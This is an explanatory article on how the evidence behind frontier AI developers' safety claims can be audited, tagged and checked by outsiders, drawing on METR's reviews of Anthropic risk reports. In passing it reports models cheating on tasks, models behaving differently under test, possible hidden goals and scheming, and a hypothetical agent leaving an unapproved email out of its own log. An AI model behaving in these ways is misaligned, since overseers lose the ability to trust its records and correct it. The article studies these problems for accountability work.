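# Provenance of AI safety claims: evidence tags, audit trails and outside access to developers' logs

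## Safety claims and the evidence behind them

A safety claim is a published statement that an AI model or system is safe enough, below a danger threshold, or adequately safeguarded. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these claims when they release a model, and they usually hold nearly all of the evidence. The provenance of a piece of evidence is the record of who produced it, how they produced it, and who has handled it since. For a safety claim, that record is mostly on the developer's computers, as test logs and notes of decisions. How far an outsider can believe the claim depends on who gets to read those records and how the developer kept them.

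In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) name users, insurers, investors and policymakers as parties who are affected by AI systems but have little ability to scrutinize them. An insurer may have to price a policy for a product that runs on a model, or a government department may have to decide whether to buy it, without reading the developer's records.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a test result becomes a safety claim when somebody uses it to argue that the model can be released, that it stays under a threshold, or that a safeguard is adequate. Until then, a score on a general-knowledge test, for example, only describes the model. The argument can be implicit. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) counts a table or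 scorecard as a claim if it invites the reader to infer that the risk is under control.

### Where the claims appear

Most safety claims reach the public in a system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its behavior, testing and safeguards. (A model card is the older and usually shorter form.) A safety framework comes earlier and sets out danger thresholds and the steps the company commits to taking if a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High" capability, and during development for those that reach "Critical". Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

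In a risk report, a developer argues how much danger its models pose in total, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 report was 186 pages long. Developers also file safety documents with regulators, in some cases because the law now requires it.

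A reader often needs several of these documents to piece together one claim. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the models' hacking ability and refers readers to the August risk report for the reasons the company had become less certain about risk.

### One claim, followed down

Take an invented example. A developer publishes the sentence "the model poses low risk of helping with cyberattacks".

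Calling a risk "low" is a judgement that somebody at the company makes, without a formula, after looking at test results, safeguards and likely attackers. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had put the risk from misaligned behavior at "low" where a later section had "very low". A reader could have caught the mistake by comparing the two sections, but could hardly have caught it from the evidence alone. Insiders also disagree about these ratings. Anthropic had one of its own Claude models review a section of the August 2026 risk report and published the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review disclosed that the decision to raise the risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company".

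The judgement rests on a score from an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the model might have solved 12 of 40 practice hacking challenges. Readers can conclude little from that score unless they know the tasks, the instructions, the tools and time the model had, the number of attempts and the grading rule. They also need to know which checkpoint (saved version of the model) the developer tested and whether its safeguards were on.

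Each attempt leaves a transcript, which is a log (a record of events written as they happen) of the model's instructions, reasoning, actions and results. The transcripts show what happened in the 28 failures. The model may have lacked the skill, refused, run out of time, or solved the challenge but been marked wrong by a faulty grader. Each of these scores zero, but only a lack of skill is good evidence that the model could not help an attacker.

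If the developer also keeps a chronological record of who ran each test, who read the results and who approved the wording of the safety claim, that record and the logs together form an audit trail. An outsider could use it to reconstruct how the claim was produced. With enough detail about the test, an outsider could also attempt a replication, which means repeating the evaluation independently of the people who first ran it.

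Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is a fairly generous test of how many layers of evidence a public reader can reach in practice, because it has a whole section on hacking. The layers are the same as in the invented example, although the claim is the opposite: Anthropic found the model so capable that it withheld the model from general release.

Anthropic gives a fair amount of detail about the scores. It ran 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, ten times each, and the model solved all 35. Anthropic warns that the figures may differ from earlier ones because it had found its grader marking successful submissions as wrong. Another test required the model to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic ran 250 trials, five for each of 50 kinds of crash, and gave half marks for partial control. It discloses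 that the test left out the browser's process sandbox, one of the defenses a real attacker would face.

Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic removed them and reran the test. Surprisingly, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then did better than before, even though the test had lost its two best targets. Anthropic's staff offer a hypothesis "based on inspecting a few transcripts". The section describes the model's instructions without printing them and includes none of the 250 transcripts, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the hypothesis or look for a different one.

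The same section summarizes tests by evaluators outside Anthropic. They tested an early snapshot of the model on private simulated networks, where it completed one attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, according to the card's estimate. Anthropic does not name the evaluators there, and the networks are private, so readers of the card have only Anthropic's summary.

Readers may also be unable to check whether the evidence supports a judgement. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic argues that human research, not AI assistance, drove a recent jump in capability. Its most direct evidence is interviews with the people involved, which Anthropic says is the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly" because the details of the research are sensitive.

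Outside reviewers who have an agreement with a developer can see more of the evidence than the public can. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Redaction, the removal of such material before others see a report, can extend even to an appendix's title. One entry in the public report's table of contents reads only "Appendix redacted".

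### How little developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly scorecard of what developers of large general-purpose models make public. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

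A handful of the indicators bear directly on safety claims:

| What the company discloses | Companies, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Code and prompts to rerun them | 2 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to rerun those | 1 |
| Tests of whether its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to rerun those | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |

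The last row matters because a high score may reflect memory more than ability if the model saw the test questions during training. A refusal test can instead understate risk, since a model trained on the exact prompts in the test may refuse those but comply when they are reworded. Without a figure for the overlap between test and training data, a reader cannot tell how much to discount a score. One criticism in the Claude model's review of the August 2026 risk report was that some evaluations had leaked into training data, according to The Next Web.

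The Index is better evidence of how transparent companies were in a given year than of how their transparency changed. Its average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still led with the drop. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine carried over unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the others stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* makes the same comparison but cautions that the criteria changed. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that did so scored considerably higher. The 2025 scores also describe the flagship models of May 2025, so they leave out the risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026.

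### The weightiest claims are the hardest to check

In most of machine learning, the more a result matters, the more researchers must disclose so that others can rerun it. Vishwarupe and colleagues find the reverse in frontier safety, where more important results come with less disclosure, and call this an "evidential inversion".

| Kind of claim | Consequence | What outsiders usually get |
|---|---|---|
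| Standard result, such as an image-recognition score | Low to moderate | Code, model weights and a fixed test set |
| Score on a general capability test | Moderate | Often the prompts |
| Pass rate on a safety test | High | A summary statistic |
| Summary of attempts to draw out weapons help | Very high | Prose, without the protocol |
| Conclusion about systemic risk | Shapes regulation | No traceable method |

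The invented cyberattack claim belongs in the bottom row. Vishwarupe and colleagues use a very similar claim, "low risk to critical infrastructure", as one of their examples, and say the usual support for it is a vague methodology and testers from inside the company.

Reruns matter because safety scores are fragile. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Chouldechova and colleagues (2025), who studied attack success rates, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets a model to misbehave. Differences in these rates between systems often came from how researchers measured them rather than how good the attacks were. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two.

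The main example Vishwarupe and colleagues use is the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a center at the Alan Turing Institute each published evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment are redacted, the capability results rely on internal methods, and third parties cannot reproduce the safety-relevant claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure anywhere, which makes these gaps more significant.

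Anthropic published the conclusion of its risk assessment but only part of the reasoning for it. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company puts the risk of harmful autonomous action by the model at "very low, but higher than for previous models". One supporting argument is that earlier models showed no dangerous hidden goals and that this one was developed through a broadly similar process. In a footnote to that argument, Anthropic says it removed some content to protect intellectual property.

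The inversion is an argued position, and the ratings in the ranking are the authors' own reading of the field. Some of the inversion has an innocent explanation, because the tests with the gravest consequences tend to have the materials that are most dangerous to publish. But that cannot explain all of it. Ten of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published capability results but withheld the code and prompts, and many capability tests are ordinary mathematics or programming exams with nothing hazardous in them.

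### Why developers withhold evidence

Misuse is the strongest reason. A set of prompts that reliably draws weapons advice out of a model is useful to anyone who downloads it, and so is a working software exploit. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who want far more disclosure, accept that developers may be unable to share some of this material even with confidential reviewers. (Their remedy is a system of disclosure tiers in which such evidence supports only weaker claims.)

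Developers also cite security as a reason for withholding information, since describing how a company protects and monitors its models may help someone bypass those protections. Wan and colleagues think security justifies less secrecy than developers suggest. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators.

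Developers often cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. Anthropic redacts text that is commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit", and Anthropic itself judges that balance. Samadi notes that OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarize results to protect intellectual property or safety. Privacy is also a concern, because logs of real use contain what people typed.

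Wan and colleagues suspect that companies are also influenced by sales and legal risk, since capability scores help to sell a model and a published finding of risk could help somebody sue. They also cite IBM's score of 95 as evidence that companies can choose to disclose more. That is true of training costs and data sources, but IBM's Granite is a small model with openly released weights, and its tests probably contain much less that would be dangerous to publish.

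A company can withhold details from a document to prevent misuse, preserve privacy or keep trade secrets. The first two reasons protect other people, while the third protects the company. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should stay confidential. They conclude that independent experts should read them under confidentiality, as financial auditors and security testers already do with other companies' secrets, because outsiders have good grounds to distrust firms "checking their own homework".

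Anthropic redacted one incident in full from its August 2026 risk report. The Claude model that reviewed the section judged the incident among the most informative about how well the company's models are aligned, and argued that Anthropic could have printed an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was still grateful for how much the company had volunteered, some of it alarming, presuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The public cannot test that presumption, but some outside reviewers partly can, because Anthropic promised them the unredacted text in its April risk update and asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

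## How to state a claim so that records can settle it

A reviewer with every log in hand still could not check the sentence "our agent is safe", because no log entry could count for or against it. (An AI agent is a system built on a model that takes actions, such as sending email, with little step-by-step direction.) Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out what such a sentence lacks. A claim about an agent is auditable when whoever makes it specifies four things before anyone reads a record:

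- the policy the agent is supposed to follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, meaning which findings lead to which verdict

A claim that every action in scope met a policy is "contradicted" if the records establish that even one of those actions broke the policy. It is "supported" if each action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. Even a well-stated claim can be undecidable if a log has been lost.

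A claim of the form "for every action in this set, the policy held" is much harder to support than to contradict, because one counterexample makes it false. Suppose an agent sends three emails, two with approval and one without, and leaves the unapproved one out of its log. The log is identical to the one it would have written if it had sent only the two approved emails, in which case the claim would be true. An auditor who has only that log can therefore neither support nor contradict the claim. Zhao proves this under a simple model in which the audited company may omit actions from its own records but never invents them, and everyone else's records are accurate. Supporting the claim requires a record that would have shown any violation, usually one the agent does not write itself.

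Zhao adapted the method from accounting. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for accountants who check statements other than past financial accounts. Before accepting such a job, the accountant must establish that the subject is identifiable and measurable, that there are suitable criteria for measuring it, and that the evidence can probably be obtained. In Zhao's version, the subject is the actions and period, the criteria come from the policy, and the evidence is the records. Under the standard, "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria. If the conditions for accepting a job are not met and the client cannot fix the problem, the accountant must decline it unless the law requires it. A reviewer of AI safety claims could adopt the same rule and refuse to give a verdict on "low risk" until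 the developer defines "low".

Zhao leaves out materiality, the accountant's allowance for errors too small to matter. Under the rule above, one unapproved email in a million contradicts the claim. A company that finds this too strict could write a tolerance into the decision rule, such as "at least 99.9% of emails", provided it does so beforehand.

### One claim about email, five states of evidence

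In Zhao's example, a firm has an agent that summarizes documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao turns this into the auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a grant, a permission that a signed-in person approved before the email went out. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does.

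Three records, each written by a different system, would settle the claim: the agent's own log, an authorization server's log of grants, and a mail gateway's log of every external delivery. Zhao invented these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent.

In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but it doesn't record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't settle the claim.

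In **State B**, all three logs are available for one email, and they agree. The server recorded a person approving the grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and hash. This email complied with P-7. The March claim as a whole remains undecidable until the auditor matches every other delivery to a grant.

**State C.** The gateway delivered an email to a press address. The agent's log shows that somebody clicked to confirm it in the chat window, but the server holds no grant for it, and under P-7 a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count. This contradicts the March claim only if the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant, because otherwise the grant could exist but be missing from the log.

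**State D.** For another email, the agent's log again contains no reference to a grant, but the firm has lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The grant may have been in the lost log, so the verdict is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

**State E.** The agent's log is signed and the signatures verify, but the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account and the log has only three. Signatures can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

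State C alone refutes the March claim, and filling the gaps in D and E would not change that. Without State C, the claim could not be settled. Even complete records would not show what the person who clicked "confirm" understood, or who is legally responsible.

### What claims about frontier models need

P-7 is easy to apply because a grant either exists or does not. Developers seldom state claims about frontier models in yes-or-no terms. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company explained this to mean that the models did not pose "a significant risk" of autonomous actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes. This explanation leaves both the size of the risk and the size of the contribution undefined.

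Google DeepMind has argued publicly that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt by six outside reviewers to check this claim. They could not find a definition of "severe harm", so they adopted their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers still thought the argument was more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

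Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into five types and list the artifacts (materials such as prompts, code and scoring rules) that a reviewer would need for each:

| Type of claim | Example | Artifacts needed | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging protocol, scoring rubric, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
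| Effect of alignment training | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | Training configuration, the model that scored outputs during training, test pipeline, original checkpoint | The scoring model and the pipeline |
| Red-team summary (testers acting as attackers) | No help with weapons above the threshold | Protocol, threshold and its rationale, scope of the test set | Protocol and rationale |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreak prompts, the written principles used in training, rubric, checkpoint | Jailbreak prompts and rubric |
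| Risk summary | Low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, methodology, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear methodology and any independent access |

Most of these artifacts would help a reviewer rerun a test, but the reviewer also needs the transcripts to check what happened the first time. A claim that rests on an evaluation should therefore name both the artifacts and the transcripts.

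Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require a claim inventory with any paper that makes frontier safety claims. The inventory would list each claim with its scope, the artifacts needed to evaluate it, who may see them (the disclosure tier) and the known uncertainties. The scope statement would name the checkpoint, the test environment and the parts of the system that were switched on, such as monitoring or human escalation.

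Vishwarupe and colleagues give a sample inventory for an invented model, with three entries. The first is that the model stays below a danger threshold for weapons help on 2,400 internal prompts. The second is that training changed the refusal rate on a public test from 71% to 94%. They write that the training "reduces" the rate, but the figures next to the word make the slip easy to catch. The third entry reports 90 days of use without escalating incidents, and they label it as unable to justify a release. An imagined review panel accepts the first claim with caveats. One caveat is that the automated judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts. If that rate held for all 2,400, around 190 of the judge's decisions would be in doubt.

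The inventory does not include a decision rule or who wrote each record, so a drafter should add both from Zhao's list. Samadi would also have the drafter state which threat the claim addresses and which decision depends on it, such as delaying a release.

Scores also need a baseline. Zhao reran a public test of rules that flag agents with more permissions than their task requires. The best-known set of rules in the excerpted results, based on guidance from the security group OWASP, scored 0.654 out of 1, but flagging every agent scores 0.601.

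### A "very low" risk, rewritten

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that there was a "very low" risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR found that the crucial question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, had "<50% chance" as its lowest answer, so employees who put the chance at 40% and at 0.1% would have chosen the same option.

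Five of the 16 first gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages. Anthropic then wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and judged the sentence inaccurate. In Zhao's terms, "all 16 said no" is contradicted, while "none of the 16 believed it" is undecidable because one answer is missing. The decision rule determines whether the first or the revised answers count, and that choice could have changed the result.

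The company could instead have published four claims like these. The numbers are invented, and finished claims would also include the version of each survey, task set or approval policy.

| Checkable claim | Records and their writers | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| In their first written answers, all 16 employees put the chance of replacement within three months below 1% | Timestamped answers, exported from the survey software by staff outside the report team | One first answer of 1% or more |
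| With the tools that staff use, the model completed fewer than 10 of 50 week-long research tasks, given three attempts at each | Transcripts and grades, written and held by an outside evaluator | Ten or more completed tasks |
| A named employee approved every training run above a set size before it began, during the three months before the report | List of runs from the computing cluster; approvals from a separate authorization server | One run with no approval in a complete approval log |
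| The computing power needed to reach a fixed test score fell by less than half in six months | Training records from the research team; usage records from the cluster operator | A fall of half or more |

The first claim uses an answer option that METR recommended. On the survey as Anthropic ran it, the five initial answers would contradict this claim, and the other 11 are too coarse to support it. The fourth claim responds to METR's objection that AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose the direction of the research. A company could therefore truthfully rule out full automation and still face much of the danger. METR suggested tracking the efficiency of training methods as an earlier warning.

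No record can settle whether the four claims together amount to "very low", because that is a judgement. Records also cannot show what the model might do with better tools than anyone has tried, or what the 16 employees privately believed. The report also assumed that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, such as biology. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument for it, ideally with comparisons between fields. Such evidence could make the assumption more plausible but would not settle it.

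METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research. It found the evidence in the risk report itself inadequate.

### How checkable claims go wrong

**The scope shrinks until the claim is trivial.** Zhao's rewrite of the email claim is narrower than the firm's statement, since it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. A less scrupulous firm could limit the claim to one quiet afternoon and truthfully report that the records support it. The IAASB describes a company that asks an accountant to report only on its programs with good environmental results, leaving out bigger programs with worse results. The accountant is supposed to consider whether a report on just those programs meets readers' needs.

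A simple protection is to print the original claim above the narrowed one and list what the narrowing left out. Zhao's worksheet starts with the claim as stated. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that a record of a decision must state what the decision does not establish, because people read "released" as "cleared for any use". Using a form does not guarantee that this information is recorded, though. Brandes tested an automatic format check on invented records, and it accepted one whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty.

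**Somebody picks the threshold after seeing the result.** *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much the choice of scoring method can change a finding. The study collected 60,112 scored results from six models under a pre-registered plan, meaning one filed publicly before the experiment. Scoring refusals by keyword, instead of using a model as judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In a smaller follow-up, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form moved measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. The two forms used different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the measurement and not a change in the models. A developer that chooses its scoring rule after seeing the results can therefore often determine the finding. Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

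Plans sometimes have to change. Gringras found that questions meant to test sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not test a safety property. The study added a new set in an addendum and kept the old one as a control, so readers can see and judge the change. Similarly, under the accounting standard, an accountant may not agree to new terms without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained under the old ones. Anthropic partly followed this practice with its survey by disclosing in the Opus 4.6 system card that five people had initially answered differently.

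**Finding no evidence of harm can be mistaken for showing that a system is harmless.** According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), most AI research sets out to show what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what nobody can make it do. "We observed no harmful outputs" sounds like a finding that nobody can make the system produce any, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials. Kaur (2026) works out how in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

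If a model gives a harmful response to a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it gives none across *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. A clean result on AdvBench therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.57%, or one in 174. To keep the chance of a false pass under 5%, a tester needs about 300 prompts to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, about 3,000 for one in a thousand, and about 30,000 for one in ten thousand.

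A clean test result is good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare, catastrophic ones. Even the upper bound it gives on the failure rate is optimistic, because benchmark authors often write many prompts from the same template, and these provide less information than independent prompts would. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. A developer could publish it in place of "no harmful outputs observed" without running more tests.

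A claim has to specify what was counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers cannot work out the failure rate per response, which is what matters to users.

A test may also find no dangerous ability because it is bad at detecting one. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have the ability and reporting how often the test detects it. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models, but almost none publish the detection rate.

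## How to tag a claim with the source of its evidence

An evidence tag is a short structured label on a claim that gives the source of the evidence and how far anyone has checked it. Equally precise claims can rest on very different evidence. For example, "The model completed fewer than 10 of 50 research tasks" could come from transcripts that an outside evaluator holds or from a spreadsheet that the developer's staff filled in.

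### What goes in a tag

| Field | What to enter | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | Checkpoint, tools and safeguards; dates of the test | Applying a result to a model nobody tested |
| Kind of evidence | Measurement, inference, expert judgement or absence of incidents | Reading an opinion as a test result |
| Producer | Who ran the test or gave the opinion | Taking a developer's own result for an independent one |
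| Record | Who wrote the underlying log and who could have altered it | Trusting an outside check of records that the developer controls |
| Coverage | What the record includes, what it leaves out and why | Taking part of a record for the whole |
| Checker and access | Who reviewed the evidence, who paid them, what they saw and what they could not verify | Treating a quick read and a full rerun as the same "external review" |
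| Redactions | What the developer removed, its reason, and whether the checker agrees | Assuming that the missing text is harmless, or that it is damning |
| Expiry | A date, and the events that end the tag sooner | Relying on a result after the facts have changed |

The first field should describe the whole setup, not just name the model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model with reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test. The testers had used different software to run it. The same weights can also produce different results through different hosting services.

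All four kinds of evidence appear in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examines Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. The model's score on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether it can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, is a measurement. Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 probably has no dangerous goals because it resembles Opus 4.5 is an inference. The survey of 16 employees provides expert judgement, and METR gave some weight to the absence of incidents during weeks of public use.

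A measurement may be wrong because the test was faulty, while an inference may be wrong because it rests on a poor comparison. For example, after seeing non-public details of the training, METR concluded that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed too much for Opus 4.5's behavior to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

The coverage field comes from Ghanem and Al-Bander's *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). They want every important record to state whether the recording finished, what it was drawn from, and what it leaves out. They cite a company that took digital fingerprints of web pages. For 74 addresses, its software stopped reading at its built-in limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Those fingerprints were correct and nobody had tampered with them, but they may have covered only the first part of each page.

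"Reviewed by METR" would be a poor entry for the checker field, as METR's 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report shows. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also had permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. A useful entry would list the written answers, the single interview and the unverified estimates. (Brundage and colleagues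 propose a scale for the strength of an audit as a whole, the AI Assurance Levels.)

The expiry field should list events that would invalidate the claim, as well as a date. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed the assumptions that must hold for its conclusion to apply to later models. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since that developer might have weaker safeguards. This assumption could suddenly become false even if the model doesn't change. In its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR also notes that the claims cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

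### How METR labels its own conclusions

METR's two reviews of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 record most of the information an evidence tag would contain, although METR does not use that term.

**Version.** METR reviewed the report as Anthropic sent it on February 11, 2026, and again after Anthropic revised it on March 3. In the second review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Its rating of Anthropic's reasoning about whether standard training produces dangerous goals rose from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient". METR recommends using the review of the February version because it covers the report as originally received. Someone who read only the second review could credit Anthropic with arguments it had improved after METR's comments.

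**Non-public evidence.** METR attaches the label "issue resolved by private correspondence" when information from Anthropic settled an objection but does not appear in the report. For example, Anthropic wrote that one test had failed to draw out the model's full ability but did not give the score. Anthropic told METR privately that performance was low, and METR withdrew its objection but kept the label. Anthropic then added information to the March version, so METR removed the label.

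Readers can tell from the label that METR was satisfied, but not whether it should have been. Private information can also reduce one concern while raising another. Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

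METR read all five redacted passages and assessed their scope, Anthropic's reasons for redacting them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of those four passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" as a reason. METR thought the public lost little from the redactions, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

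METR also disclosed the limits on its independence. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review and veto its publication. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how the model was trained, and says it wants future agreements to leave out the veto.

**Subclaims.** METR rates the quality of the reasoning separately from whether it agrees with the claim. These are its ratings for the February version:

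| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
| Standard training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
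| Its limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | Significant issues | Agree |

METR accepted the overall conclusion but remained unsure about one of the four main claims supporting it. The four claims are partly separate reasons for low risk, so a model that could hide its goals might still be unable to carry out a complex plan under monitoring. METR doubted the claim about hiding goals partly because the model might recognize tests, and partly because Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehavior. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, against five for Opus 4.5, though it warned that the setup and the checks for cheating differed between the two models.

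METR also used evidence from outside the report, and it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use. Evidence from public use needs its own entry in a tag, because a developer deciding whether to release its next model will not have it for that model. Its value also depends on how thorough the search for incidents was. In 2025 METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents.

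### Grading the evidence

A reader with dozens of tags to compare will want a summary of each. Vishwarupe and colleagues base theirs on who can examine the evidence:

| Disclosure tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | Serve as ordinary empirical evidence |
| 2, controlled | A confidential panel or approved independent auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | Serve as strong evidence, with qualifications |
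| 3, restricted | Nobody outside the developer | Give context, but not justify a release or show that a model is below a danger threshold |

They call the principle behind the last row "right-scaling". A developer may withhold evidence from all outsiders, but then has to weaken the claim to match. So the 90 days without incidents in their sample inventory could not justify a release. An absence of incidents did make METR more confident in Opus 4.6, but anyone could have looked for public reports of incidents with that model.

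Authors would propose a tier for each claim, and reviewers could challenge it. For the most dangerous material, a panel of five to seven people would also check that the evidence was sensitive enough to justify secrecy, then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. Each accepted paper would carry the label "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". The pilot would take at most five papers per review cycle, so most developers' claims would not reach a panel.

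A disclosure tier does not show whether the evidence is genuine. A developer could edit its logs, publish all of them, and still earn Tier 1.

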